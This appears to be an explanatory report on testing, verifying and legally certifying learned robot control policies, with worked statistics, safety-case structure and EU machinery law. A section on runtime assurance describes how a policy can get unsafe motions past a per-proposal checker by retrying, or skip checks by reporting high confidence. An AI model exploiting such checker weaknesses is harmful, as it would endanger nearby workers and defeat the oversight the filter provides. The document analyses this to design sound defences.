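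Careful scorers still make mistakes. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the team's nearly 2,700 real-world recordings and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of them. This level of disagreement hardly matters when two policies differ by 30 points, but it matters a lot for a claim that failures stay below 1%, because scoring errors may outnumber the failures.

Evaluations should record unsafe events separately from task failures. In one of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' tasks, putting an energy bar on a tray, a run counted as a success even if the arm hit something on the way. Their scoring sheet for a pancake-flipping robot records whether the robot collided with anything. Policy B succeeded in 11 of 17 runs and collided in two, while policy C succeeded in only 4 of 23 but never collided. An assessor who saw only success rates would rank B above C and learn nothing about collisions.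 The evidence on collisions is thin, though, because 23 runs without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 12%.

Software can record some of these events. For a bowl-pushing task, Kress-Gazit and colleagues wrote a rule in signal temporal logic that requires the hand to stay above a set height whenever it touches something. A program then used the contact sensor and the arm's position to score every run. A similar rule for the returns bench could use the distance between the hand and the worker, measured by equipment that the robot's filter doesn't use.

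Finally, the tester has to decide before the first trial when she will stop. If she runs trials until the results look good, she will eventually get good results from a mediocre policy. The bounds above require her to fix the number of trials in advance. Other methods let her stop early, but she has to choose the method in advance too.

### Is version 2 better than version 1?

Suppose the manufacturer retrains variant C's VLA. Version 1 completed 42 of 50 test picks and version 2 completed 46 of 50, so failures fell from 8 to 4.

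*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a study of robot policies trained with the help of language models, reports its success rates with the Wilson interval, a standard way to put a margin of error on a proportion. For a success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

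This gives 71.5% to 91.7% for version 1 and 81.2% to 96.8% for version 2. The intervals overlap, but the engineer should still run a direct test, because the LBM Team warns that one can sometimes distinguish two policies whose intervals overlap.

If the two versions were equally good, the 12 failures would fall at random among the 100 picks. Version 2 would then get four or fewer 18% of the time, and a gap at least this large in either direction would appear 36% of the time. The usual threshold is 5%, so the test doesn't establish an improvement. The two intervals combined give a range for the true difference of 5 points worse to 21 points better.

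Testing both versions in the same 50 situations helps separate a real difference from chance, but not enough here. In the most favourable case, version 2 failed only where version 1 also failed, so their results differed in four situations, all in favour of version 2. If the two versions were equally reliable, four differing results would all favour the same version one time in eight, or 12.5%.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues prefer to estimate the probability that one policy is better, assuming at the start that every success rate is equally likely. This method gives a 12% chance that version 1 is better. A manufacturer who has to ship one of the two could sensibly pick version 2, but shouldn't advertise it as an improvement. A conventional test needs about 260 picks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 84% and 92%.

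Policies with similar success rates can also fail in ways that differ in safety. Two of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' policies put the energy bar on the tray in 13 and 14 of 20 trials, which is too close to show that either is better. But the first mostly failed by missing or dropping the bar, while the second always picked it up and sometimes put it in the wrong place. With a wine glass at the returns bench, dropping it could leave broken glass near the worker, while putting it in the wrong place would be a sorting error.

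### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Testers who find no clear result after 50 trials are tempted to add 20 more, and each extra check raises the risk of a false alarm, meaning an apparent difference that is due to chance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) showed in simulations that repeating a conventional test as results come in raises the rate of false alarms above the test's stated 5%. The paper's method, STEP, lets testers check the results after every pair of trials. The tester sets a maximum number of trials, and the software calculates in advance which success counts justify stopping at each point, so that the total risk of a false alarm stays within 5%.

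STEP and two older sequential methods were tried on real robot arms. The table gives trial counts per policy or condition, and its ranges cover all three methods.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run | Trials needed for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late version of a policy | 56% and 92% | 50 | 17–23 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 7–14 |
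| Putting a carrot on a plate, Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

The gap in the carrot comparison is eight points, the same as the gap between the two versions of variant C. Snyder and colleagues estimate that settling the carrot comparison would take about 500 trials per policy. *Physical AI* warns that a difference between 60% and 70% over 20 trials may be noise, and many robotics papers rely on samples of about that size.

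Scoring partial progress can shorten a test. In *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026), each trial gets a score $r$ between 0 and 1, for instance the share of subtasks completed. A running total of evidence, $X$, starts at 1 and changes after every pair of trials:

$$X_{n+1} = \big(1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big)\,X_n.$$

The weight $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1, and the software adjusts it using earlier results. The tester concludes that the new policy is better when $X$ reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05. If the new policy is no better, $X$ doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the tester checks. Even with the most favourable pairing and $\xi = 1$ throughout, $X$ for version 2 of variant C would double only four times, to 16.

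Snyder and colleagues applied the method to the LBM Team's recorded trials on five real tasks. A fixed plan used 500 trials. STEP, which uses only success or failure, would have used 376, and the new method with progress scores would have used 286. On an apple-cutting task, 50 trials per policy were too few to distinguish the policies by success rate, but 29 were enough with progress scores.

Progress scores are an imperfect measure of safety because a policy that gets further through its task isn't always safer. When the instruction is harmful, as in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, a policy that makes more progress brings the fork closer to the socket.

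### Rankings from many sites

*RoboArena* (2025) built a public ranking of seven policies from more than 600 comparisons on real robots at several universities. Evaluators chose their own tasks and surroundings, ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which, and said which did better. The ranking was more accurate than one from conventional central tests. However, all the robots were of one type, so a warehouse operator using another type might not be able to rely on the ranking instead of running tests.

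*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to four types of robot, from a cheap single arm to the G1 humanoid. Full-time operators made 5,699 blind comparisons of five VLAs and three general-purpose AI agents, none of them adapted to the tasks, at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. In a second series, each VLA got the same 100 demonstrations for each of 20 set tasks and then attempted the tasks.

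The results suggest that a policy's test results on one robot are a poor guide to how it will rank on another. Nguyen and colleagues found little agreement between the rankings on different robots, with a Kendall's W of 0.24, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. After the extra training, GR00T N1.7 did best on the cheap arm and π0.5 did best on two other robots, though each type of robot had its own tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement. The rankings before training were also a poor guide to those after it. On the G1, no policy completed any of the five tasks, although average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

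Rankings also take many trials to stabilize. When pairs of policies were chosen at random, the order reached about 90% agreement with the final ranking after roughly 1,000 comparisons. Choosing the most informative pairs cut this to 400–500. Even a stable ranking only compares policies with one another, so the best of eight may still be unsafe at the returns bench.

A test result also applies only to the set of weights that was tested. The LBM Team notes that its statistics describe the particular policies it tested and do not account for randomness in training. If the manufacturer retrained version 2 on the same data, the new policy could score differently from the one that completed 46 picks.

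### How far simulated trials can help

A simulator can run thousands of picks overnight without endangering anyone, and it can start every policy from exactly the same scene, but chance still affects the results. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs ten trials per task and reports that a success rate near 50% is then uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task.

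More simulated trials reduce the uncertainty about the failure rate in the simulator, but not the difference between the simulator and the real bench. A million simulated picks without a failure would put the rate in the simulator below 0.0003%. The real rate could still be 2% if, say, the simulator models parcel tape as less sticky than it is.

The LBM Team ran some tasks both in simulation and on a real robot, and expected higher success in simulation. But for two tasks, every policy did better on the real robot. In the first, turning a mug upright, the simulator had stopped the robot too early, and applying the same time limit to the real recordings gave similarly low scores. The team hasn't explained the result for the second, placing a kiwi fruit. Agarwal's safety filter cut collisions by more than half in simulation and by almost three quarters on a real arm. This comparison is rough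 because the simulated and real robots were different and the real arm made only 16 runs with the filter. The arm still touched the hazard in 19% of those runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 43%.

Developers often justify using a simulator by showing that its success rates correlate with real ones. A high correlation shows that the simulator can rank policies, but not that its rates are accurate. If five policies succeed 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time in simulation and exactly half as often in reality, the correlation is a perfect 1. An engineer who relied on the simulated 90% rate would expect 100 failures in 1,000 items and get 550.

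A better use of the simulator is to correct it with real trials. The engineer runs the same situations in both worlds, measures the average difference and adds it to the result of a much larger simulated test:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{simulated rate} + \text{average of (real} - \text{simulated) over the pairs}.$$

Suppose variant C succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated picks. In 50 situations tested both ways, it succeeds 44 times in simulation and 40 times in reality, which is 8 percentage points lower. Subtracting those 8 points from 90% gives an estimated real success rate of 82%. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, this method reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when paired results correlate strongly, but not at all when the correlation is near zero. It helps only if the differences between paired results vary less than the real results do. When real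 and simulated results vary equally, the correlation between individual trials must be above 0.5, which is a stricter condition than a correlation between the average scores of different policies.

The correction is less reliable for rare accidents. If the 50 real trials include no collision, they provide little evidence about whether the simulator's collision rate is right. For these accidents, simulation is more useful for finding failures that engineers can then try to reproduce. The LBM Team found that a policy never left its starting position in 89 of 200 runs of a simulated cup-turning task, a failure an engineer would want to check for on the real arm.

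### What formal verification can cover

A proof covers every case within its assumptions, including cases that testing could miss however long it continued. The eigenvalue calculation for the cart on its track is such a proof. If a small neural network replaces the cart's hand-written rule, a proof is harder but often still possible. Verification software takes a range of positions and velocities and calculates, layer by layer, the range of outputs for each neuron. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between 0 and 1, a neuron that computes $\max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$ outputs a value between 0 and 2. The software then combines the possible commands with the cart's equations to find every state the cart could reach. If none of these states is unsafe, the proof is complete for that starting range.

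Vincent and colleagues note that such methods usually place strict limits on how complex the policy and the model of its surroundings can be. Variant C's VLA exceeds those limits. The cart's rule has two inputs, while a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and nobody has exact equations for how a kettle's cord catches on a crate. It is also unclear what to prove, because a safety rule is about hands and crates but the network receives pixels, and no formula picks out all the images in which a worker's hand is in the crate.

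Zheng and colleagues therefore advise engineers to verify the smaller components and the connections between them, but not the large model. In variant C, those components include the speed cap, the monitor's switching rule and the fallback that brakes the arm. Proofs about them depend on how well the equations match the machine. A mismatch between the two is why the delivery robot of Jäger and colleagues strayed much farther in reality than in simulation.

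Zheng and colleagues propose connecting a learned component to a verified one through written contracts that state what each component assumes and what its output should satisfy. For variant C, a contract might say that in normal warehouse lighting the camera network's estimate of the distance to a hand is wrong by at most 5 centimetres. If the barrier filter adds 5 centimetres to its safety margin, it can have a proof that holds whenever the contract does. Sampling is again needed to estimate how often the contract holds. If 300 measurements from separate situations, rather than from six seconds of video, all stay within the 5 centimetres, the network breaks the contract at most about 1% of the time.

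## Making the safety case and keeping it valid after updates

A safety case is a single argument that a robot is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim about the whole robot and divides it into smaller claims, until each rests on evidence an assessor can check. This evidence can include proofs about a braking routine, counts of clean test picks and an operator's training record, each of which covers only part of variant C.

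For variant C, the top claim could be that the robot is acceptably safe for sorting returned household goods at this bench, in normal warehouse lighting, beside one trained worker. The safety case covers only these conditions, so the same robot with the same weights would need a new case before it could tidy a nursery.

### Four claims and their evidence

The top claim divides into four subclaims, applied here to the invented robot. The robot's filter applies only fixed limits on speed and space.

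| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The button and the scanner stop the arms before they injure the worker | Failure data for the parts, measured stopping distances, wiring that bypasses both models | She reaches in above the scanner's beam |
| The filter blocks every command that breaks the limits on speed and space | Proof for the braking routine, tests that the real arm follows the equations | A second route from the VLA to the motors |
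| The planner and VLA rarely cause harms that the filter can't detect | Test picks from the operating conditions, with a separate series for dangerous goods | New weights or a new kind of goods |
| The operator can do what the case expects of her | Trials with real workers on an ordinary shift | Too many questions, or nobody at the bench |

An assessor can recalculate the safety case's claim about the scanner. Suppose the hand moves at 0.25 m/s, the scanner takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm brakes at 2 m/s². The arm stops after 0.225 seconds. In that time the hand travels 4 centimetres, and a worker walking toward it at 1.6 m/s covers 36 centimetres. The scanner therefore has to detect her while she is at least 40 centimetres from the hand. The real safety case would use measured values and allow for errors in them.

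The claim about the learned models is much weaker. If one returned item in 100 is dangerous, a robot that handles 1,000 items a day handles ten dangerous ones. After 300 trials with dangerous goods and no failures, the failure rate could still be 1%, or one mishandled dangerous item every ten days. Where such a mistake could start a fire, the manufacturer needs safeguards that don't depend on the models. The worker could remove everything with a battery before the crate reaches the robot, or the recycling bin could be metal with a lid.

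A line in the manual is poor evidence for a safety case's claim that the operator will catch the planner's mistakes. A better test is to have the planner suggest the wrong bin ten times during a normal week and count how often she corrects it. If she approves three of the ten wrong suggestions, the safety case can't treat her approval as a reliable barrier.

All four claims also depend on a complete hazard analysis.

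### AMLAS and UL 4600

The scanner cannot detect anything above its beam. Suppose the manufacturer closes this gap with a camera network that detects people and cuts the power when someone leans over the crate. This is variant D, which is identical to C except that a learned model now performs a safety function.

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for arguing that one such component is safe enough. Each of its six stages adds a part of the argument. For variant D, the stages might go as follows.

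1. State the network's job in the robot and the hazard it protects against, here a moving arm striking someone who leans in.
2. Turn this into requirements that a tester can measure, such as detecting an arm over the crate within a tenth of a second, with or without gloves.
3. Show that the training and test images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They should include dark sleeves, gloves and people of different heights.
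4. Record how the developers trained the network and why they chose this model.
5. Test it against the requirements with images that its developers have not used.
6. Install it and check that it still works with the robot's own camera, dust and lighting.

The method was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before use. It therefore suits D's detector better than it suits the VLA, whose supplier may have pretrained it on data that the robot's manufacturer never sees.

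UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 with self-driving vehicles in mind, applies to the whole product. It sets no required number of test hours or maximum accident rate. The developer writes a safety case that has to address the standard's long lists of topics and known pitfalls, and an independent assessor then checks it. UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds in use. For variant C, one could be how often the filter corrects the VLA. If the case assumed 10 corrections a shift and the log shows 60, the policy is encountering situations its tests didn't cover, even if nobody has been hurt.

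The two methods complement each other, since a UL 4600 case for variant D could contain an AMLAS argument for the detector. Neither provides the evidence, so a manufacturer can follow every stage and still have tested too few sleeves.

### Keeping safety functions out of the learned policy

Variant C's case follows a common strategy. Programmed components perform the safety functions, so the case needs no proof about the VLA.

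The strategy works only for harms that a separate device can detect. No safety function in variant C detects a cracked kettle on its way back to the shop or a power bank in the cardboard, so the safety case has to rely on the planner's or the worker's judgement for these. Keeping the safety functions programmed can therefore make a case look stronger than it is to a reader who assumes they cover every harm.

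### When EU law requires an outside assessor

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, also treats safety functions separately. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories in Annex I, Part A, that need an outside assessor, called a notified body. Two of these concern machine learning. Point 5 covers safety components sold separately, if they have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensure safety functions. Point 6 covers machines with such a system built in, but "in respect only of those systems", according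 to the wording reproduced by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

The notified bodies read this literally. Their joint guidance, *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, 2026), limits the assessment to the system embedded in the machine.

The next table applies points 5 and 6 to the invented robots. No authority has ruled on such cases, and a robot could still need an outside assessor under another category.

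| Variant | Learned components | Do they ensure a safety function? | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Item detector | No | No |
| B | Planner and item detector | No | No |
| C | Planner and VLA | No | No |
| D | Planner, VLA and person detector | Yes, the person detector | Of the person detector, if it counts as self-evolving |

On the layer scale adapted from Mitchell and colleagues, variant C is at level 5 for tasks, targets and motion, yet the two points don't apply to it. Variant D differs only in its emergency stop, which rises from level 1 to level 2 because a network now chooses between two written branches, stop and carry on. That small change means a notified body must assess variant D. A high autonomy grade is therefore a poor guide to whether the law requires an outside assessment.

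Some versions of C would be closer to D. If a vision-language model chooses which object a barrier filter protects, as in AEGIS, and the manufacturer relies on the filter to prevent injuries, a learned component helps ensure a safety function. A VLA trained to refuse dangerous instructions arguably performs a safety function too if the manufacturer counts those refusals as a protective measure in the risk assessment. The manufacturer then can't also describe the VLA as irrelevant to safety.

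### Is a model frozen before sale "self-evolving"?

Variant D's detector learned from labelled images, but its weights stay fixed after sale. Whether it needs an outside assessor depends on what "self-evolving behaviour" means, and the regulation doesn't define the term.

Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues that the law still covers frozen models, because it applies to behaviour that emerged from training and is hard to predict, whenever the training took place. Intertek cites no official source, and as a certification company it would gain work if this wider reading prevailed. Slides by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) appear to exclude systems that are already fully trained.

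The wording gives some support to the narrower reading. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties, and a product must have both. The second condition would be redundant if every trained model were self-evolving.

The recitals, which explain a law's purpose, are less clear. Recital 55 in the adopted text of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen detector can't learn during use, but nobody programmed its response to each image, so it may meet only one of the exclusion's two conditions. Recital 54 gives the systems' data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for outside assessment. Freezing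 a network's weights doesn't reduce its opacity or its dependence on data, which favours Intertek's reading.

The European Commission has not settled the question. Its guide to the regulation will be "purely supportive and non-binding", according to the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from a company that sells compliance software, reports that the expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, covering cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The group writing the draft on AI safety functions had not yet fully approved it.

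Until this is settled, the manufacturer of variant D should probably plan for an assessment by a notified body. If the narrow reading is right, the manufacturer will have paid for an extra check of the component that protects the worker's head and arms. If the wide reading is right and the manufacturer skipped the check, it will have sold a machine without a compulsory assessment.

### Duties on limits, logs and correction

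The term also matters for variant C because Annex III of the regulation sets extra duties for machines with self-evolving behaviour that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. Some of these duties apply even without a learned safety function. The control system must never cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

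A filter can keep the arm inside the movement space because the programmers can describe that space in coordinates. Keeping the robot to its task is harder, because Variant C's planner writes free-form sentences and a VLA that can sort kettles may also try to wipe the bench if instructed to. The programmers could restrict the planner to one template, "put [item] in [bin]", with listed items and the three bins. This would lower the planner's tasks grade from 5 to 4. The VLA's motion grade would stay at 5, since the template doesn't determine how the arm gets there.

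Three other duties, which apply to every machine, directly affect the returns bench. First, the machine must not drop or throw an object it is holding, so a gripper that opens when the scanner cuts the power would not comply. Using a spring to hold the gripper closed would solve this problem. Second, the design should avoid monitoring that requires long concentration. Third, foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations. A manufacturer therefore can't address a collision hazard by telling the worker to watch the arm all day and press the button in time.

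The regulation requires two kinds of log.

| What the machine records | Which machines | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and each version of the safety software uploaded after sale | All | Five years after the upload |
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | Those with self-evolving behaviour and varying autonomy | One year after collection |

Both logs exist only to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. Neither clearly covers the VLA in variant C, because the VLA isn't safety software. A separate rule requires the machine to collect evidence of changes to its installed software, but that evidence won't show what the network did at a given time. The manufacturer should keep its own record of the VLA's version, the planner's instructions, the filter's corrections and roughly the last minute of commands before every stop.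 Otherwise, if the arm hits someone, an investigator may be able to identify the scanner software that was running but not the policy that was moving the arm.

### The move out of the AI Act's main rules

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. A camera network that detects people near a machine could fall under both this act and the Machinery Regulation. Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. EUROGIP explains that the technical duties for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must write the relevant duties into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 through a delegated act, a type of secondary law.

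The main argument for the move is that applying two laws to one component can lead to overlaps and contradictory interpretations. Without the move, Variant D's manufacturer might have to assess the detector under the AI Act and then again as part of the robot under the Machinery Regulation. Lawmakers also pointed to the specific nature of machinery, which a sector law may suit better than rules that also cover many other uses of AI.

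People who work beside these machines have reason to object that the move replaces duties already in law with a promise to write equivalent ones. If the delegated act is late or weak, a warehouse worker could have less protection than someone affected by a high-risk AI system in another sector. EUROGIP notes that lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but that the result depends on what the act contains. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements apply. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may also use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet those requirements.

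### What the robot standards cover

If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the product is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In April 2026, the European Commission had almost finished comparing about 670 existing standards with the new regulation. It planned to restrict some where they don't cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A robot that meets a recognised standard may therefore still need separate evidence for its learned components.

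Robot standards mostly set requirements for hazards and safety functions, whatever produces the motion.

- ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the installations around them. It suits variant C's stops and speed limits, but it has no acceptance test for a learned motion policy.
- ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots. It requires that wrong autonomous decisions not cause an unacceptable risk, without specifying how to show this for a neural network.
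- ISO 25785-1 is a project for robots that must actively balance, such as humanoids. Cutting the power makes variant C's arms stop, but it can make a humanoid fall on the person it was meant to protect.
- China's standard system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, published in 2026, has six parts, one of them on safety and ethics. It organises the standards that committees are to write and isn't itself a test that a robot can pass.

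For variant C, the standards therefore support the claims about the programmed stops and the filter much better than the claim about the models.

### When the argument survives a new policy

Manufacturers may want to replace a VLA several times during a robot's life. If the safety argument rested entirely on the filter, they would not have to repeat it for each new policy. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when this is possible. They use "generator" for anything that proposes actions, whether a VLA, a language-model planner or even an adversary. The paper is mathematical and includes no robot experiment.

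A common way of checking proposals fails. Suppose a checker tests each motion separately and wrongly accepts a dangerous one 5% of the time. When it rejects a motion, the VLA proposes another. If every proposal is dangerous and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts one within $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k.$$

If a checker wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe motions and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. If it makes the same error on every proposal, the chance stays at 5% however many attempts are made. If no two attempts could both be wrongly accepted, 20 attempts would guarantee an acceptance. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can get an unsafe motion accepted without trying to outwit the checker, because a policy that draws its actions at random and tries again after a rejection will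 keep proposing different motions. A new version that makes more attempts could therefore be more dangerous behind the same checker.

Wan and colleagues' alternative is to calculate the whole set of permitted commands before looking at the proposal. Let $\hat A_t$ be this set at step $t$, and let $V(x_t)$ be the commands that are in fact safe in the robot's true state $x_t$, meaning that they respect the limits and leave the fallback able to recover. The checker has to keep the probability of a single kind of failure low:

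$$P\big(\hat A_t \not\subseteq V(x_t)\big) \le \alpha_t.$$

The probability that the permitted set contains a dangerous command must be at most $\alpha_t$. If the set contains none, no VLA can pick one, however often it tries. Wan and colleagues prove that this probability bound is also necessary for a limit on unsafe proposals that holds for every generator, because the worst possible generator would find any dangerous command in the set.

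Two more conditions turn this into a guarantee for the robot. The generator must have no other route to the motors, and a verified fallback must take over whenever the proposal is outside the set. With $\eta$ for the remaining risk in the fallback and its proof, the probability of breaking the safety limits in $T$ steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t + \eta,$$

whichever policy is running, and even if someone replaces it halfway through.

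Adding up the risk of each decision can quickly give a useless limit. Variant C makes 1.44 million decisions in an eight-hour shift, so a risk of one in a million per decision adds up to a limit above 100%. Wan and colleagues recommend calculating the permitted set exactly and putting all the uncertainty into the estimate of the robot's state. If that estimate stays within its error margin for the whole shift with probability $1-\Gamma$, the limit becomes $\Gamma + \eta$, with no sum over decisions. The margins must all hold at the same time. If twelve joint angles have independent errors and each has a 95% chance of lying within its interval, all twelve do so at once only 54% of the time.

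Simplex monitors and barrier filters can meet the condition when they have the robot's full state and a correct model of its motion. Variant C's filter on speed and space comes close to this because it uses joint sensors and fixed boundaries. A more complex filter can lose the guarantee in ways that are easy to miss.

Updating the generator can invalidate the safety case if the generator influences the permitted set. Wan and colleagues warn against skipping the check when the generator reports high confidence, because a generator that always reports high confidence would never be checked. Exempting the target object from a barrier filter can have a similar effect if the planner names the target. A new planner that mistakes a gloved hand for a returned glove could remove the filter's protection from the hand.

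Evidence about the cameras can also depend on the old policy. Suppose testers found that the distance estimates were accurate in 300 situations, all recorded while version 1 moved the arm. Version 2 may lift boxes higher and block a camera's view of the worker, so the filter's error margin may no longer hold even though the filter hasn't changed. The guarantee carries over only if the margin holds for every policy, for instance because the cameras sit where the arm can't block their view.

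Some ambiguity can't be resolved by any filter. Imagine that packing paper in the crate sometimes covers a hand, and that the sensors can't tell whether one is there. Wan and colleagues prove that

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the risk when the hand is there, $\beta$ is the chance of blocking a safe reach when it isn't, and $\delta$ measures how well the sensors distinguish the two situations, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If $\delta$ is 0.2 and the designers accept a risk of 1%, the filter must block at least 79% of the safe reaches. A better policy would not help. The designers could add a sensor under the crate, or keep hands out of it with a lid.

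Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the limits in the filter. After an update, the manufacturer can keep the filter's proof but has to renew the evidence for the claim about the learned models. Wan and colleagues conclude that a manufacturer can replace the generator without a new safety argument. That is right for variant C's collisions with the worker's side of the bench, but not for the power bank or the cracked kettle, where the only evidence is about the models themselves.

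### When an update means starting again

The European Union defines "substantial modification" narrowly. It is a physical or digital change, made after the sale, that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

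A VLA update that the manufacturer planned is therefore not a substantial modification. But the original risk assessment should already address the software updates the manufacturer foresees, in more detail than a general promise to improve the model. For example, the assessment could restrict updates to the same arms, goods and speed limits, and specify a fixed set of tests that each version must pass before release.

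If a warehouse retrains the VLA with its own recordings and the manufacturer didn't plan for this, the change may legally count as a substantial modification. It probably would if the new policy swings long items toward a walkway and the warehouse has to add a second scanner and connect it to the emergency stop. If the new policy only breaks more glasses, the risk has increased but may require no new protective device, so the change might not qualify. The engineering work may still need to be repeated even if the change doesn't meet the legal test.

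The engineering rule can be simpler. The grader regrades the robot when someone or something else takes control of any row in the decision table, or when the options in that row change. The engineers retest the robot when the weights, the operating conditions or a measured assumption changes. The table applies this rule to possible changes at the returns bench.

| Change | Regrade? | What to repeat |
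|---|---|---|
| New VLA weights | No, if inputs and outputs stay the same | Policy tests, including dangerous goods, and sensor checks that depend on how the arm moves |
| Speed cap raised from 0.25 to 0.5 m/s | No | Stopping distances and scanner position |
| Garden chemicals added to the returns | No | Hazard analysis and tests with the new goods |
| Planner restricted to a template | Yes, tasks fall from 5 to 4 | Planner tests |
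| Camera network added to detect people | Yes, emergency stop rises from 1 to 2 | The whole stop function, probably with a notified body |
| Operator moved from the bench to a remote office | Yes, the operator's rows change | Response times, restart procedure and network delay |

Changing the speed cap can invalidate evidence elsewhere in the safety case. At 0.5 m/s, the arm from the earlier calculation needs 0.35 seconds to stop, and the scanner has to detect the worker at 67 centimetres instead of 40. If the scanner still triggers at 50 centimetres, the first claim is false even though nobody has changed the scanner.

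In variant D, a new detector may also need a new certificate. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, a certificate for an examined type is valid for at most five years. Physical Intelligence released π0.5 and π0.7 a year apart, and a detector updated at that pace would go through several versions before its certificate expired. The manufacturer should agree with the notified body beforehand which changes require a new examination.

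All of this assumes that updates come as separate versions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that when a model learns during use, training and deployment become a single process. Engineers could still test variant C each morning if it learned from the operator's corrections every night, but if it learned after every pick, the policy would change before they finished testing it. Such a policy would also clearly be self-evolving, so its manufacturer couldn't avoid the extra duties by arguing about the term.

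### Who answers for a learned robot

In EU machinery law, most duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that makes the robot and markets it under its own name. The manufacturer's programmers choose the limits, the safety functions and the operating conditions. The manufacturer is also responsible for the VLA's behaviour, even if it bought the model from someone else and can't inspect it.

If the model's supplier sells software that performs a safety function, it has its own duties as a manufacturer under the regulation. The company that sells variant D's person detector as a separate product would therefore need to have the detector assessed under point 5. The robot's manufacturer wouldn't then have to get the whole robot certified merely because it contains the detector. The supplier of variant C's VLA has no such duty, because the VLA performs no safety function. The robot's manufacturer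 should use the contract to get what it needs for its safety case: a fixed version, notice before any change, and the right to test a new version and return to the old one. A supplier that runs the VLA on its own servers could invalidate the manufacturer's tests by updating it without notice.

The warehouse that uses the robot has to keep it within the operating conditions, for instance by not sending it crates of garden chemicals before anyone has tested the robot with them. If the warehouse substantially modifies the robot, it has to carry out a new conformity assessment, as a manufacturer would. The worker at the bench controls the approvals and the stop button, but the design has to allow for foreseeable mistakes. If she presses the button late, that doesn't excuse a design that relied on her pressing it quickly.

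Compensation after an injury follows separate rules. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured worker may have a claim against the supplier of a defective VLA as well as the robot's manufacturer. Investigators will need a record of versions and commands to find out whether the VLA, the filter or a change by the warehouse caused the injury, but the regulation doesn't clearly require anyone to keep one.
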